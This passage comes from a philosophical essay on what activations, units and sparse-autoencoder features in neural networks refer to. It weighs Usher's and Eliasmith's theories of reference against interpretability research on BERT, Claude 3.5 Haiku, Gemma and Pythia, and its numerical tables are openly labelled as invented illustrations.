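Combining the collections would settle some cases. In 38% of the comparisons between two collections, the activation ranges of the top ten sentences overlapped. In the rest, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than any top sentence from the other, so a combined top ten would contain only sentences from the first. This is how forward responses should be compared, but it covers only the kinds of sentence in the four collections. A fifth collection, of recipes or computer code, might contain something that activates the neuron even more strongly.

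The top ten sentences are also a very small part of the evidence, only ten out of 164,246 in the Quora collection. Eliasmith's hypothesis concerns how a vehicle responds across the whole range of stimuli, and another of the team's tests comes closer to measuring this. For every neuron, they sorted each collection into five equal groups by how strongly the sentences activated it. Then, for 915 words and symbols that were common in all four collections, they checked whether each one's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group.

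Within one collection, the frequency changed steadily for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. It changed steadily in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, and in the same direction in all four for about 1.6%. If the collections were independent, chance would produce such same-direction agreement in about one in a hundred million pairs. Some dependences in BERT therefore hold across very different stimulus distributions. They appear most often for the quotation mark and words like "can", "is" and "are", which are less striking than song titles or battles.

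The study covers just one model and a few dozen annotated sets, and the team looked at earlier layers only informally. It is still strong evidence against relying on one collection, because a single neuron whose apparent meaning changes with the collection is enough to show the danger.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons why its results may avoid the illusion. First, it studies "next-token neurons", each associated with predicting one particular word or piece of a word, and these should behave more consistently than the neurons in BERT. Second, it uses the Pile, a large dataset that combines many smaller ones, and each set of top examples draws on at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activation only in one kind of text, such as ordinary prose. A varied dataset is more likely to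 turn up a rival candidate, but someone still has to choose what the dataset contains.

### What is easier than in a brain

To estimate the joint distribution for one blowfly neuron, researchers had to tether a fly and record from it for a long time. From an artificial network, Bolukbasi and colleagues obtained about 480 million activations, one for each pairing of 768 neurons with 624,712 sentences. Anyone with a copy of the network can record every unit on any input and, apart from small rounding differences, get the same values when they repeat the input years later. The units don't fatigue or adapt between tests, so if each test starts afresh, Brette's problem of a code that changes while the stimulus stays the same does not arise.

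The probabilities can also be exact if the set of inputs is small enough. A researcher can try all 901 inputs instead of estimating how often z is on. Even for a larger network, once a researcher has chosen a finite collection of inputs and specified how common each one is, they can calculate the forward and backward probabilities for any labelled class by counting.

Eliasmith hoped that his theory would let researchers discover what a vehicle refers to instead of stipulating it. They would measure how strongly a group of neurons depends on many features of the environment, and give up their first guess if the neurons depended more strongly on another feature. He expected some of the answers to be surprising. Artificial networks suit this procedure because a researcher can test thousands of candidates on the same recordings. But a computer can compare only the candidates that somebody has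 labelled or taught it to recognise. In the BERT study, recording the activations was easy, but people still had to read the sentences and work out what they had in common.

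## What an activation could refer to: inputs, words or the world

An image classifier is a network that sorts pictures into categories. When someone photographs a dog, light from the dog falls on the camera's sensor, the camera converts the light into a grid of numbers (the pixels), and the network's first layer later receives these numbers. If a unit in a late layer is active for most pictures of dogs, it might refer to dogs, to the light on the sensor, to the pixels or to activity in an earlier layer. The dog affects the unit only through the pixels, so by the data processing inequality the unit depends at least as strongly on the pixels as on dogs.

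Eliasmith rules out a cause as the referent if a computational description accounts for the activation's dependence on it. This seems to exclude pixels, because a classifier is a function of its pixels and any description of its computation must mention them. In his three-layer categorizer, Eliasmith treats the input x as the first layer and as a vehicle. Pixels are therefore more like activity in the retina than like the light that strikes it.

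Once the pixels are ruled out, the strongest candidate for what the unit refers to is the light on the camera's sensor, which is outside the computation but causally closer to the unit than the dog is. This is the photon objection again. It is harder to answer for an image classifier than for a person, because the classifier can't also hear or smell dogs.

Eliasmith concludes that a person's "unicorn" vehicle refers to depictions of unicorns in paintings and films, because no unicorn has ever transferred energy to anyone's brain. A classifier has likewise encountered dogs only in pictures. Eliasmith adds that if unicorns existed, the "unicorn" vehicle would depend more strongly on them than on depictions. But dogs do exist, and the classifier's "dog" unit still depends at least as strongly on pictures of dogs as on dogs themselves. If depictions can be referents, the unit seems to refer to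 pictures of dogs.

### Are tokens part of the computation?

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The network then converts each token into a list of numbers. Tokens are at least as clearly part of the computation as pixels are.

Excluding the tokens makes little difference, however. The typed text determines the tokens, and with most modern tokenizers the text can be recovered from the tokens. An activation therefore shares exactly as much information with the typed text, which is outside the network, as with the tokens.

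It also seems wrong to exclude tokens in every case. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second, more interpretable model to imitate the network's neurons using 30 million *features*, learned components of which only a few are active at a time. Many of these features seem to be active just for the word "small" or just for the word "hot", and others track which language an opening quotation mark belongs to. The natural view is that these features represent words and punctuation marks. A condition that rules this out in advance has the same fault as one that stops brain states from representing other brain states.

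### Four candidates for a "Paris" feature

Suppose a language model has a feature that researchers have labelled "Paris". They run the model on 10,000 passages and count how often the feature is active. The figures are invented.

| Kind of passage | Number | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris", meaning the French capital | 60 | 57 |
| "Paris", meaning something else, such as the Trojan prince | 20 | 4 |
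| The city's name in another script, such as 巴黎 | 20 | 18 |
| The city described without its name | 20 | 14 |
| Everything else | 9,880 | 7 |

The feature might refer to the token "Paris", the city's name in any language, discussion of the city, or the city itself. The city itself is the hardest to test. Paris exists whichever passage the model receives, so its existence has zero bits of mutual information with the feature's activation. One could look for changes in the city instead, such as rain, but the activation of a feature that is active for any passage about Paris would barely vary with them.

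A better variable is whether the city helped to cause the passage. The city helped to cause the 100 passages about it. Suppose it also helped to cause 400 of the other passages, such as a Parisian's complaint about a printer, and that none of those 400 activates the feature.

| Candidate | Passages | Forward probability | Pointwise information | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token "Paris" | 80 | 0.76 | 6.25 bits | 0.038 bits |
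| The city's name in any language | 80 | 0.94 | 6.55 bits | 0.053 bits |
| Talk about the city | 100 | 0.89 | 6.48 bits | 0.063 bits |
| The city | 500 | 0.18 | 4.15 bits | 0.035 bits |

None of the three theories selects the city itself as what the feature refers to. Condition 1 of Usher's rule selects the city's name. If the list of candidates also includes the narrower class of passages that use the token "Paris" for the city, it selects that class instead, with a forward probability of 0.95. Eliasmith's hypothesis seems to use average mutual information, by which the feature refers to talk about the city. Rupert's theory doesn't apply, because it covers terms for natural kinds and Paris is a single thing.

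"Talk about the city" is also an awkward candidate for a naturalistic theory, because it contains the word "about", which is the relation the theory is supposed to explain. A theory could avoid circularity by first explaining what people's thoughts and words refer to, and then using that explanation to define candidates for the network. But the network's referents would then depend on a finished theory of human reference, whereas Usher and Eliasmith wanted to get reference from causes and probabilities alone.

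### Does text connect a network to the world?

The sceptic's case goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each word leads to more words, and nothing connects any of them to what they stand for. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same problem for language models, which work with lists of numbers (vectors) instead of symbols. They ask how these vectors could be about anything in the world, independently of how people interpret them.

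Eliasmith's theory partly answers this question. On his account, someone who hears a description of a moon rock receives energy from the rock through the speaker. Similarly, Paris has affected any language model trained on what its visitors and residents have written.

The appeal to energy is strained here. The energy in a speaker's voice comes from her food, and the energy in a data centre comes from a power station. The rock supplies no traceable part of either. But it does affect what she says, since she would have called it smooth if it had been smooth. If we replace the transfer of energy with a causal chain that passes on such differences, text can still connect a model to the world. Harnad's dictionary was connected to the world in this way too, because the people who wrote it had seen horses and rivers. So the sceptic has to accept that the words are connected to things, and can deny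 only that this kind of connection gives a vector a referent.

Eliasmith allows the connection between a representation and what it represents to be stronger or weaker. He counts a video of a flashing red light as a better representation than the sentence "There is a flashing red light" because the video depends more strongly on the light. Text tends to omit much that a recording would preserve.

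In a thought experiment, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine that surgeons give millions of people an implant at birth that records everything they see, hear and do. Engineers then train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its vectors would link the word "dog" with the sight and sound of dogs and the movements of stroking one. But like a language model, the network would still have only data from people's dealings with dogs. They conclude that links with sensory data are not the same as reference, and that sensory data and text differ only in how much information about the world they hold.

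This seems right, and the data processing inequality supports it. Whether a network learns from text or from recordings, its activations depend at least as strongly on the data as on the dogs. Causal contact is enough to make the city a possible referent, but not the strongest candidate.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, approach the question through the words that a model produces. They contrast two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. Ants could happen to trace it in the sand, in which case it means nothing. Or Luke, a logic student, could send it in a text message after reading it in a very short article. Luke's sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but it is false *about Giuseppe Peano*. Luke has therefore referred to Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano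 is false and he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel.

According to *externalism*, a tradition in philosophy, Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history. Other people used the name before Luke did, and their use goes back to Peano himself. Similarly, a person who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the text a model learns from has the same kind of history, which the sceptic overlooks by treating the text as bare strings of symbols. A model that learned the name from Luke's article might refer to Peano just as Luke does.

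Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a language model's words refer. They think the crucial question is whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense. One might object that a speaker has to draw suitable inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, but language models are best at learning such relations between words. Another objection is that a speaker must intend to use a word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a child can refer without thinking about speech communities, so any intention required must be very slight. They leave open whether a model has such an intention.

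Their last example is Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text and learns to use it competently. Most people would probably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. The example is a good reply to the claim that reference requires sensory contact, but it helps less with intentions, because Izzy is human and nobody doubts that he can have them.

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) rejects the argument at an earlier step. He draws on work about contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing happened rather than another, to argue that a word's history doesn't generally give it its reference. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth illustrates the point. On this imaginary planet, the liquid people call "water" looks and behaves like ours but is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. The history of our word may explain why it refers to H₂O *rather than XYZ*, but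 it doesn't follow that history explains why the word refers to something rather than nothing, which is the difference between Luke and the ants.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their conclusion concerns words and doesn't carry over to activations, because the activations that lead a model to produce "Peano" lack the word's history of use among speakers. A person's word and the internal state behind it can also refer to different things. Suppose descriptions of the incompleteness proof set off Luke's "Peano" state more reliably than descriptions of Peano's own work on numbers. On a statistical theory, the state might then refer to Gödel, while on externalism the word refers to Peano. Some features help to produce different words in different languages, and others help to produce no particular word, so we can't simply say that an activation inherits its referent from the word it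 helps to produce.

### Would a history of training help?

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a model's internal states as well as its output, including evidence that the arrangement of its vectors can match the arrangement of things in the world. For example, researchers have estimated the coordinates of cities from language models' vectors with better than chance accuracy. After seeing some colour terms paired with numerical codes, GPT-3 could also produce codes for terms it hadn't seen paired with any. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think such a match is enough for reference, because it is trivially easy to find *some* mapping between two sets of things.

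They therefore hold that a state refers only if it carries information about its referent through a causal connection, and if learning or selection gave it the function of carrying that information. Text can provide the causal connection indirectly. They think that models trained with human feedback are especially likely to qualify. People judge such a model's answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable.

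If every text in the training data wrongly placed the Eiffel Tower in Lyon, a network trained only to predict the next token would do best by repeating the mistake, so its success would depend on matching the texts. If people who had seen the tower then marked that answer down, success would depend on where the tower really is. The probabilities in the "Paris" table gave no reason to think that the activation refers to the city rather than to talk about the city, but human feedback can. This works only when the judges have better information than the texts contain, because judges who had only read about the tower would reward the mistake.

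In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models are increasingly part of systems that use tools. A model that can query a thermometer in Paris doesn't need anyone to have written about today's temperature there, although its activations still depend at least as strongly on the thermometer's reading as on the actual temperature. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but considers the problem unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that language models neither perceive the world nor act with intentions, but points to the internal organisation they acquire from human language.

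### One subject in several languages

Lindsey and colleagues provide some evidence about that organisation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features led to the answer. They classed 27 features, which concerned smallness, opposites and largeness, as multilingual. Of these, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified diagram of the computation for every prompt. A feature may therefore be active in a language without contributing much to the answer.

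They also replaced the features for small size with features for heat that they had found using an English prompt. The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt.

To measure how common such sharing is, the team compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either. If each text activates 100 features and they share 40, the result is 40/160, or 25%. Translations shared the largest proportion of features in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language. The proportion was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which use different scripts.

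English still has a special role. The multilingual features for "large" often have a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages. The method also has limits. The second model only approximates the first, and Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The features that respond in all three languages can't plausibly refer to the English word "small". The French *petit* and the Chinese 小 share no letters with it or with each other, but people use all three words for small things. This gives some support to the view that the features refer to a common cause rather than to any one of the words.

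Support for the subject over a particular form of words depends on the measure. As with narrow classes of dog, some form of words must score at least as high as the whole subject, so Usher's condition 1 favours the English name for the city, even though the "Paris" feature responds nearly as well to 巴黎. The average measure favours the subject, with 0.063 bits against 0.039 for the English name, because it also counts the feature's activity when the English name is absent. Rupert's provision for near ties would let the feature refer to both names.

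### Could it refer to all the forms together?

A feature that responds to several forms might refer to their union, the set of passages that contain any of them. In the extreme case, the union is a list of exactly the 100 passages that activate the "Paris" feature. The feature shares 0.081 bits with this list, more than with any other candidate. But error is impossible if a unit refers to exactly the inputs that activate it, so the passages about the Trojan prince would no longer count as mistakes.

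The obvious reply is Eliasmith's argument from simplicity. The only reason to group "Paris", 巴黎 and "the French capital" together is what they stand for. Another of Lindsey and colleagues' features is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped predict that an observation starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It also helped predict the year of volume 36 of a journal, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the first volume. These texts have no words in common, and a list of them would be endless. "Sums of a 6 and a 9" describes them all in a few words. However, sums don't transfer energy, so on Eliasmith's theory they can't be the referent.

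For "Paris", simplicity is a reason to prefer a subject over a list, but not to prefer the city over talk about the city, which is just as simple and closer to the feature. A feature that also responded to photographs of Paris would be better evidence for the city, since photographs aren't talk. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a related result from Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, who found that simple linear mappings connect the vectors of language models trained only on text with those of networks trained only on images. This result concerns how whole sets of vectors are arranged in different networks, so it doesn't show that any single feature responds to both text and pictures.

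In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found that some single neurons in CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, respond to both pictures and words. One responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to pictures of the written word "spider". When the researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This was a mistake if the network represents iPods, but not if it represents iPods *or their name*. Responding to both pictures and words makes any single form less plausible as the referent, but we would also expect this of a network that represents the union of a thing and its name.

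## Which parts of a network carry content, and whether the network uses them

Usher and Eliasmith explain what a vehicle refers to, but someone must first decide which parts of a network are vehicles. Usher's rule is especially sensitive to this choice, because condition 2 compares each state with every other state on the list. The network's units are the obvious candidates, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also study weighted sums of units, and features that they extract with a second network.

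### When one unit responds to two things

According to the *superposition hypothesis*, a layer can represent more things than it has units. Each thing has its own *direction*, a pattern of activity across the units. The directions overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as only a few things are present at once.

For example, suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and responds to three subjects. The table gives the activations of both units and three weighted sums of them.

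| Subject of passage | A | B | A + B | A − B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Contracts | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Chess | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| None of these | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A unit counts as active when its value is above 0.5. Out of 1,000 passages, 50 are about each subject and 850 are about none of them. Unit A is active for every passage about dogs or contracts and for no others. Either subject makes it ten times as likely to be active as it is overall (3.32 bits), although the two are unrelated.

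Dogs and contracts tie under Usher's condition 1, so unit A represents neither. If A failed to respond to a single contract, it would represent only dogs under this condition, even though contracts would still cause almost half of its activity. A's activity shares more average mutual information with the disjunction "dogs or contracts" (0.47 bits) than with either subject alone (0.19 bits). Eliasmith accepts a disjunction as content when a creature can't tell two things apart, but this network can tell dogs from contracts, since unit B is positive for dogs and negative for contracts.

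The weighted sums do better because each meets both of Usher's conditions: A + B is active only for dogs, A − B only for contracts, and B − A only for chess. With superposition, however, a passage about both a contract and chess leaves the two units at zero, because the two patterns cancel.

### Directions, decoders and probes

Once weighted sums count as vehicles, a network has infinitely many vehicles. The sum 1.1A + 0.9B is 2 for dogs, 0.2 for contracts and −0.2 for chess, so it is active for the same passages as A + B. If both sums are on the list, they tie under condition 2, and neither represents dogs. The problem of two brain states that track the same thing therefore arises for almost every direction in a network.

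Researchers usually find a direction by training a *linear probe*, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify a word's first letter from the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Probes are mathematically close to Eliasmith's decoders, which are also weighted sums. One minor difference is that a decoder usually estimates a quantity, while a probe usually chooses a category.

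A more important difference is that Eliasmith's decoders are part of the connections between neurons, while a probe is a separate program. In the example, the network itself computes the "dog" sum if a later unit has a weight of 1 from both A and B. Without such a unit, a probe could still detect dogs from the layer's activity. Because most networks lack the noise of real neurons, a probe can also rely on tiny differences that have no effect on later layers.

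A successful probe is therefore evidence that information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this by removing a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. High probe accuracy did not mean that the model relied on the property. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a probe's result as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use.

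### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what a researcher has trained it to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* produces a list of directions without labels, in four steps:

1. A researcher runs the network on a large collection of text and records the list of activations, x, that one layer produces for each token.
2. An *encoder* turns x into a much longer list of feature activations, z = f(Wx + b). W and b are adjustable numbers, and f sets most of the results to zero.
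3. A *decoder* tries to reconstruct x by multiplying each feature's activation by a direction, dⱼ, that belongs to the feature, and adding up the results: x̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the average of |x − x̂|² + λ Σ zⱼ.

The first term in step 4 penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises activity, which favours reconstructing each x from only a few features. Some versions instead limit the number of active features directly. In the two-unit example, an ideal autoencoder would find one direction each for dogs, contracts and chess, and would need only one active feature for a passage about a single subject.

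Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse autoencoders can recover known directions. They generated artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, from 3,200 directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. In one test, all the directions were equally common. Three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions, while the fourth recovered 99.9% of them. In a more realistic test, where some directions were much more common than others, the same three designs recovered 7% to 9% and the fourth 43%. The designs mainly recovered the most common directions.

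Real activations may not be built from directions in this way, so we can't infer from these percentages how many of a language model's features are correct. But they show that an autoencoder can reconstruct a layer well from the wrong list of vehicles.

### How researchers assign labels

Network Dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, labelled units in image classifiers by overlap. They used pictures in which people had marked the regions that showed each concept, such as a dog or a lamp. For each unit, they compared these regions with the places where the unit was most active:

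overlap = (area that is both active and marked) / (area that is active, marked or both)

The unit received the label with the highest overlap, provided that the overlap was above 0.04. This measure combines the forward and backward probabilities, since 1/overlap = 1/P(R|S) + 1/P(S|R) − 1. We can apply it to the DOG state in the wood with 100 dogs, 300 cats and 600 foxes:

| Candidate | Forward probability | Backward probability | Overlap |
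|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Large dogs | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Foxes | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Dogs or foxes | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.52 |

Overlap ranks dogs above large dogs, which avoids the problem of narrow classes in this case. But it also ranks foxes above dogs, because foxes are common, and dogs-or-foxes highest. Usher's condition 1 reverses all three comparisons. Network Dissection also has no counterpart to condition 2, so any number of units can have the same label.

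Most researchers now describe the features of language models automatically. They collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and a second language model writes a short description of what the texts have in common. This method starts from the response, as Eliasmith recommends. The description depends on which texts the researchers search, the same dependence that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

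Researchers then test the description, usually in the forward direction. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature according to its description and five that should not. The description passed if the first group activated the feature more strongly on average.

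This test resembles condition 1, but condition 1 requires a comparison with every rival, and the test compares the described class only with a few neutral sentences. The descriptions "dogs", "large dogs" and "animals" could all pass the test for the same feature. The test also doesn't check whether another feature indicates dogs more reliably, which condition 2 requires. Passing it is therefore much weaker evidence about reference than meeting Usher's conditions.

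### Splitting and absorption

Larger autoencoders often divide one feature into several, which researchers call *feature splitting*. A feature for mathematics may split into separate features for algebra and geometry. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". If the candidates include both cases, Usher's rule can assign one feature to each, and no feature represents the letter in general. This seems reasonable.

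*Feature absorption* is a bigger problem. Another autoencoder had a feature that was active for most tokens beginning with S, but not for "short". A separate feature was active for forms of "short". When Chanin and colleagues switched off this feature, the model became much worse at giving the word's first letter. Switching it off no longer had a significant effect after they removed the feature's component along the probe's "starts with S" direction, so the "short" feature was indicating the first letter in place of the general S feature.

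The penalty on activity explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions at right angles, each of length 1. Using both features takes two units of activity. A single feature that points halfway between them can produce the same activations with only √2 units, or about 1.41. Because "short" always begins with S, the autoencoder loses no accuracy by merging the two directions. Chanin and colleagues produced the same pattern in an artificial example with four known features, and found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds that other researchers had released.

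Here is an invented count for 10,000 tokens:

| Feature | Active for S-words except "short" (980) | Active for "short" (20) | Active for other tokens (9,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | 900 | 0 | 50 |
| "Short" | 0 | 20 | 0 |

When the "starts with S" feature is active, the token begins with S 95% of the time. When the "short" feature is active, the token always begins with S. The "starts with S" feature therefore fails condition 2 for the class of words that start with S. The "short" feature doesn't represent this class either, because it is much more likely to be active for the word "short" than for S-words in general.

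Condition 2 would cause this problem even without absorption. If the first feature were also active for "short", its reliability would still be below 100%. Specific states often indicate a general class more reliably than a general state does. For example, an animal's DOG state might indicate a mammal more reliably than its MAMMAL state does. Average mutual information gives a better result here, since the first feature shares 0.36 bits with whether a token starts with S and the second shares less than 0.01.

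Absorption also makes it hard to say when a feature is in error. If "words that start with S, except 'short'" is a candidate, it fits the first feature better than "words that start with S" does, and the feature is correct not to activate on "short". If we exclude this candidate as artificial, the feature's failure to activate is an error, but not one by the network, which can still give the first letter. The probe's direction seems a better vehicle for "starts with S" than either feature, since it picks up the contributions of both. This supports Eliasmith's practice of decoding from a whole population.

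### Different seeds, different features

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers set by a *seed*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with about 33,000 features, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the seed.

To compare them, Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and the similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means the two directions are identical. Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% for a larger model, Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds for the small model, about 35% of an autoencoder's features had no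 match in any of the other eight autoencoders.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One was active for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automated description scored 0.87 out of 1. The closest feature from the other seed was active for characters inside longer words. On average, features that appeared with more seeds had better descriptions. Older autoencoder designs gave more consistent results, so the 30% figure does not apply to the method in general.

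This is a bigger problem for Usher's rule than splitting is. Both seeds produced a feature for percent signs. Both features can represent percent signs if each seed's features form a separate list, but at most one can meet condition 2 if we combine the lists. So what a feature represents depends on how many times a researcher has run a program outside the network, even though the network hasn't changed.

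Eliasmith's hypothesis allows both features to refer to percent signs, but it gives no reason to prefer one run's list of vehicles to another's. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up a layer's activations, rather than a complete list of the features the network uses. If they are right, there may be no single correct list of a layer's features, but questions such as whether the layer distinguishes plural subjects from singular ones still have a single answer.

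### Random features and untrained networks

Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions that kept some of their weights at or near random values. In the first, the directions stayed fixed at random values while training adjusted the other weights. In the second, training could move the directions only slightly from their random starting points. In the third, training could not change the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. These versions did almost as well as ordinary autoencoders on the standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for automated descriptions and 0.69 against 0.72 for how well single features matched known concepts.

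They also scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of causal editing, which measures whether changing a feature alters one fact in the model's output without disturbing others. So a feature may not be one of the network's natural parts, even when changing it has a precise effect. Many different directions may give enough control over the same information.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used ordinary autoencoders but randomised the language models. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had their parameter values from before training, and others had random values with the same average and spread as the trained model's. As a control, they gave a trained model random activations in place of each token, so that a repeated word had different activations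 each time.

A language model described 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. It was then given texts with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised scores differed more in the smaller models.

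The features themselves were different. In the randomised networks, most were active for only one or a few tokens, such as "papers" or "trainers". In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. One, for example, became active for text about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this range by the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens. They stress that their result doesn't mean autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

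A random network can have such features because it still processes a given word the same way each time, and each word is rare. A feature that is active only for "papers" could meet both of Usher's conditions for that word. But the network produces gibberish whether or not the feature is active, so the feature, like skin that reddens in the sun, plays no part in any successful behaviour. A high score for a feature's description therefore shows at most that the feature depends on what the description names.

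### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separately measured a feature's relation to its inputs and its effect on outputs. They first multiplied the feature's direction by the weights the model uses to score possible next tokens, and kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The *input score* is the proportion of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the *output score*, they gave the model the words "In my experience," and increased the feature's activation, then measured how much more probable a token from the list became.

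They calculated both scores for 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, 6,800 features in all. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, it was the other way round. Features with high scores on both measures were rare.

One early feature was active for the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but increasing it moderately had no useful effect. Increasing it much more made the model repeat "school". A late feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Increasing it made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

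The input score counts only the token at which a feature is active, so a feature with a low score may still depend on something else. The "hair" feature, for example, might depend strongly on the word that comes next. Eliasmith's theory allows for this, since he wants vehicles to be able to represent things they cause, such as the position of an arm. Features with low scores on both measures were common in the middle layers. They may still be useful, because a feature for a complicated subject might have no short list of tokens.

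Features with high output scores were better for *steering*, which means changing a feature to make the model write about a chosen subject. On a standard benchmark, removing features with low output scores raised the result for one layer from 0.29 to 0.55, which is less than a twofold improvement. In a later layer, the improvement was about a fifth. Arad and colleagues report an almost threefold improvement because they compare their result with the 0.19 that the benchmark's creators obtained. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds, across several tasks and methods, that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best ones for producing it.

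Gur-Arieh and colleagues used this difference to improve descriptions. Alongside the usual method, they described each feature by the tokens it makes more probable. They tested every description against inputs, as before, and against outputs. In the output test, another model read three sets of texts, each generated with a different feature amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

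For one group of Gemma-2 features, descriptions based on inputs passed the output test about 49% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for those based on outputs. On the input test, descriptions based on inputs did better. For units in a version of Llama 3.1, they passed 86% of the time, compared with 71% to 74% for those based on outputs. Combining the two kinds of description usually gave the best results on both tests, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their output test fairly noisy.

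They also compared the two descriptions of each of 100 features that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, the output description was more general or added something new. One feature was active for text about competition in business and made words about war more probable. It seems to contribute to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", a role that neither description would have revealed alone.

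In Eliasmith's theory, what the feature depends on would determine its referent, and what it leads to would help determine its content. Usher's rule uses only what the feature depends on, so the feature would refer to business competition and its connection with war would be irrelevant.

Some features never become active for any text in a researcher's collection, so the probabilities give them no referent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied the output method to 1,850 of these "dead" features, writing prompts based on how each would affect the output. The prompts activated 62% of the features in one part of the model and 9% in another. Many of the activated features needed only a marker for the start of the text and one suitable token.

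### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes criteria that combine dependence with use. For a pattern of activations to represent a property Z in a system performing a task:

1. **Information:** the pattern carries information about Z.
2. **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task.
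3. **Misrepresentation:** it is possible for the pattern to misrepresent Z.

*Language Models as Models of Language* matches each criterion with an experiment. Suppose a language model has to choose between "is" and "are", and Z is whether the subject is plural. If a probe can read Z from the activations, the activations carry information about Z. If removing that information makes the model choose the wrong verb more often, the model was using it. To test for misrepresentation, a researcher finds sentences for which the probe gives the wrong answer and shifts the activations towards the right one. If the model then chooses the correct verb more often, the original activations misrepresented the subject.

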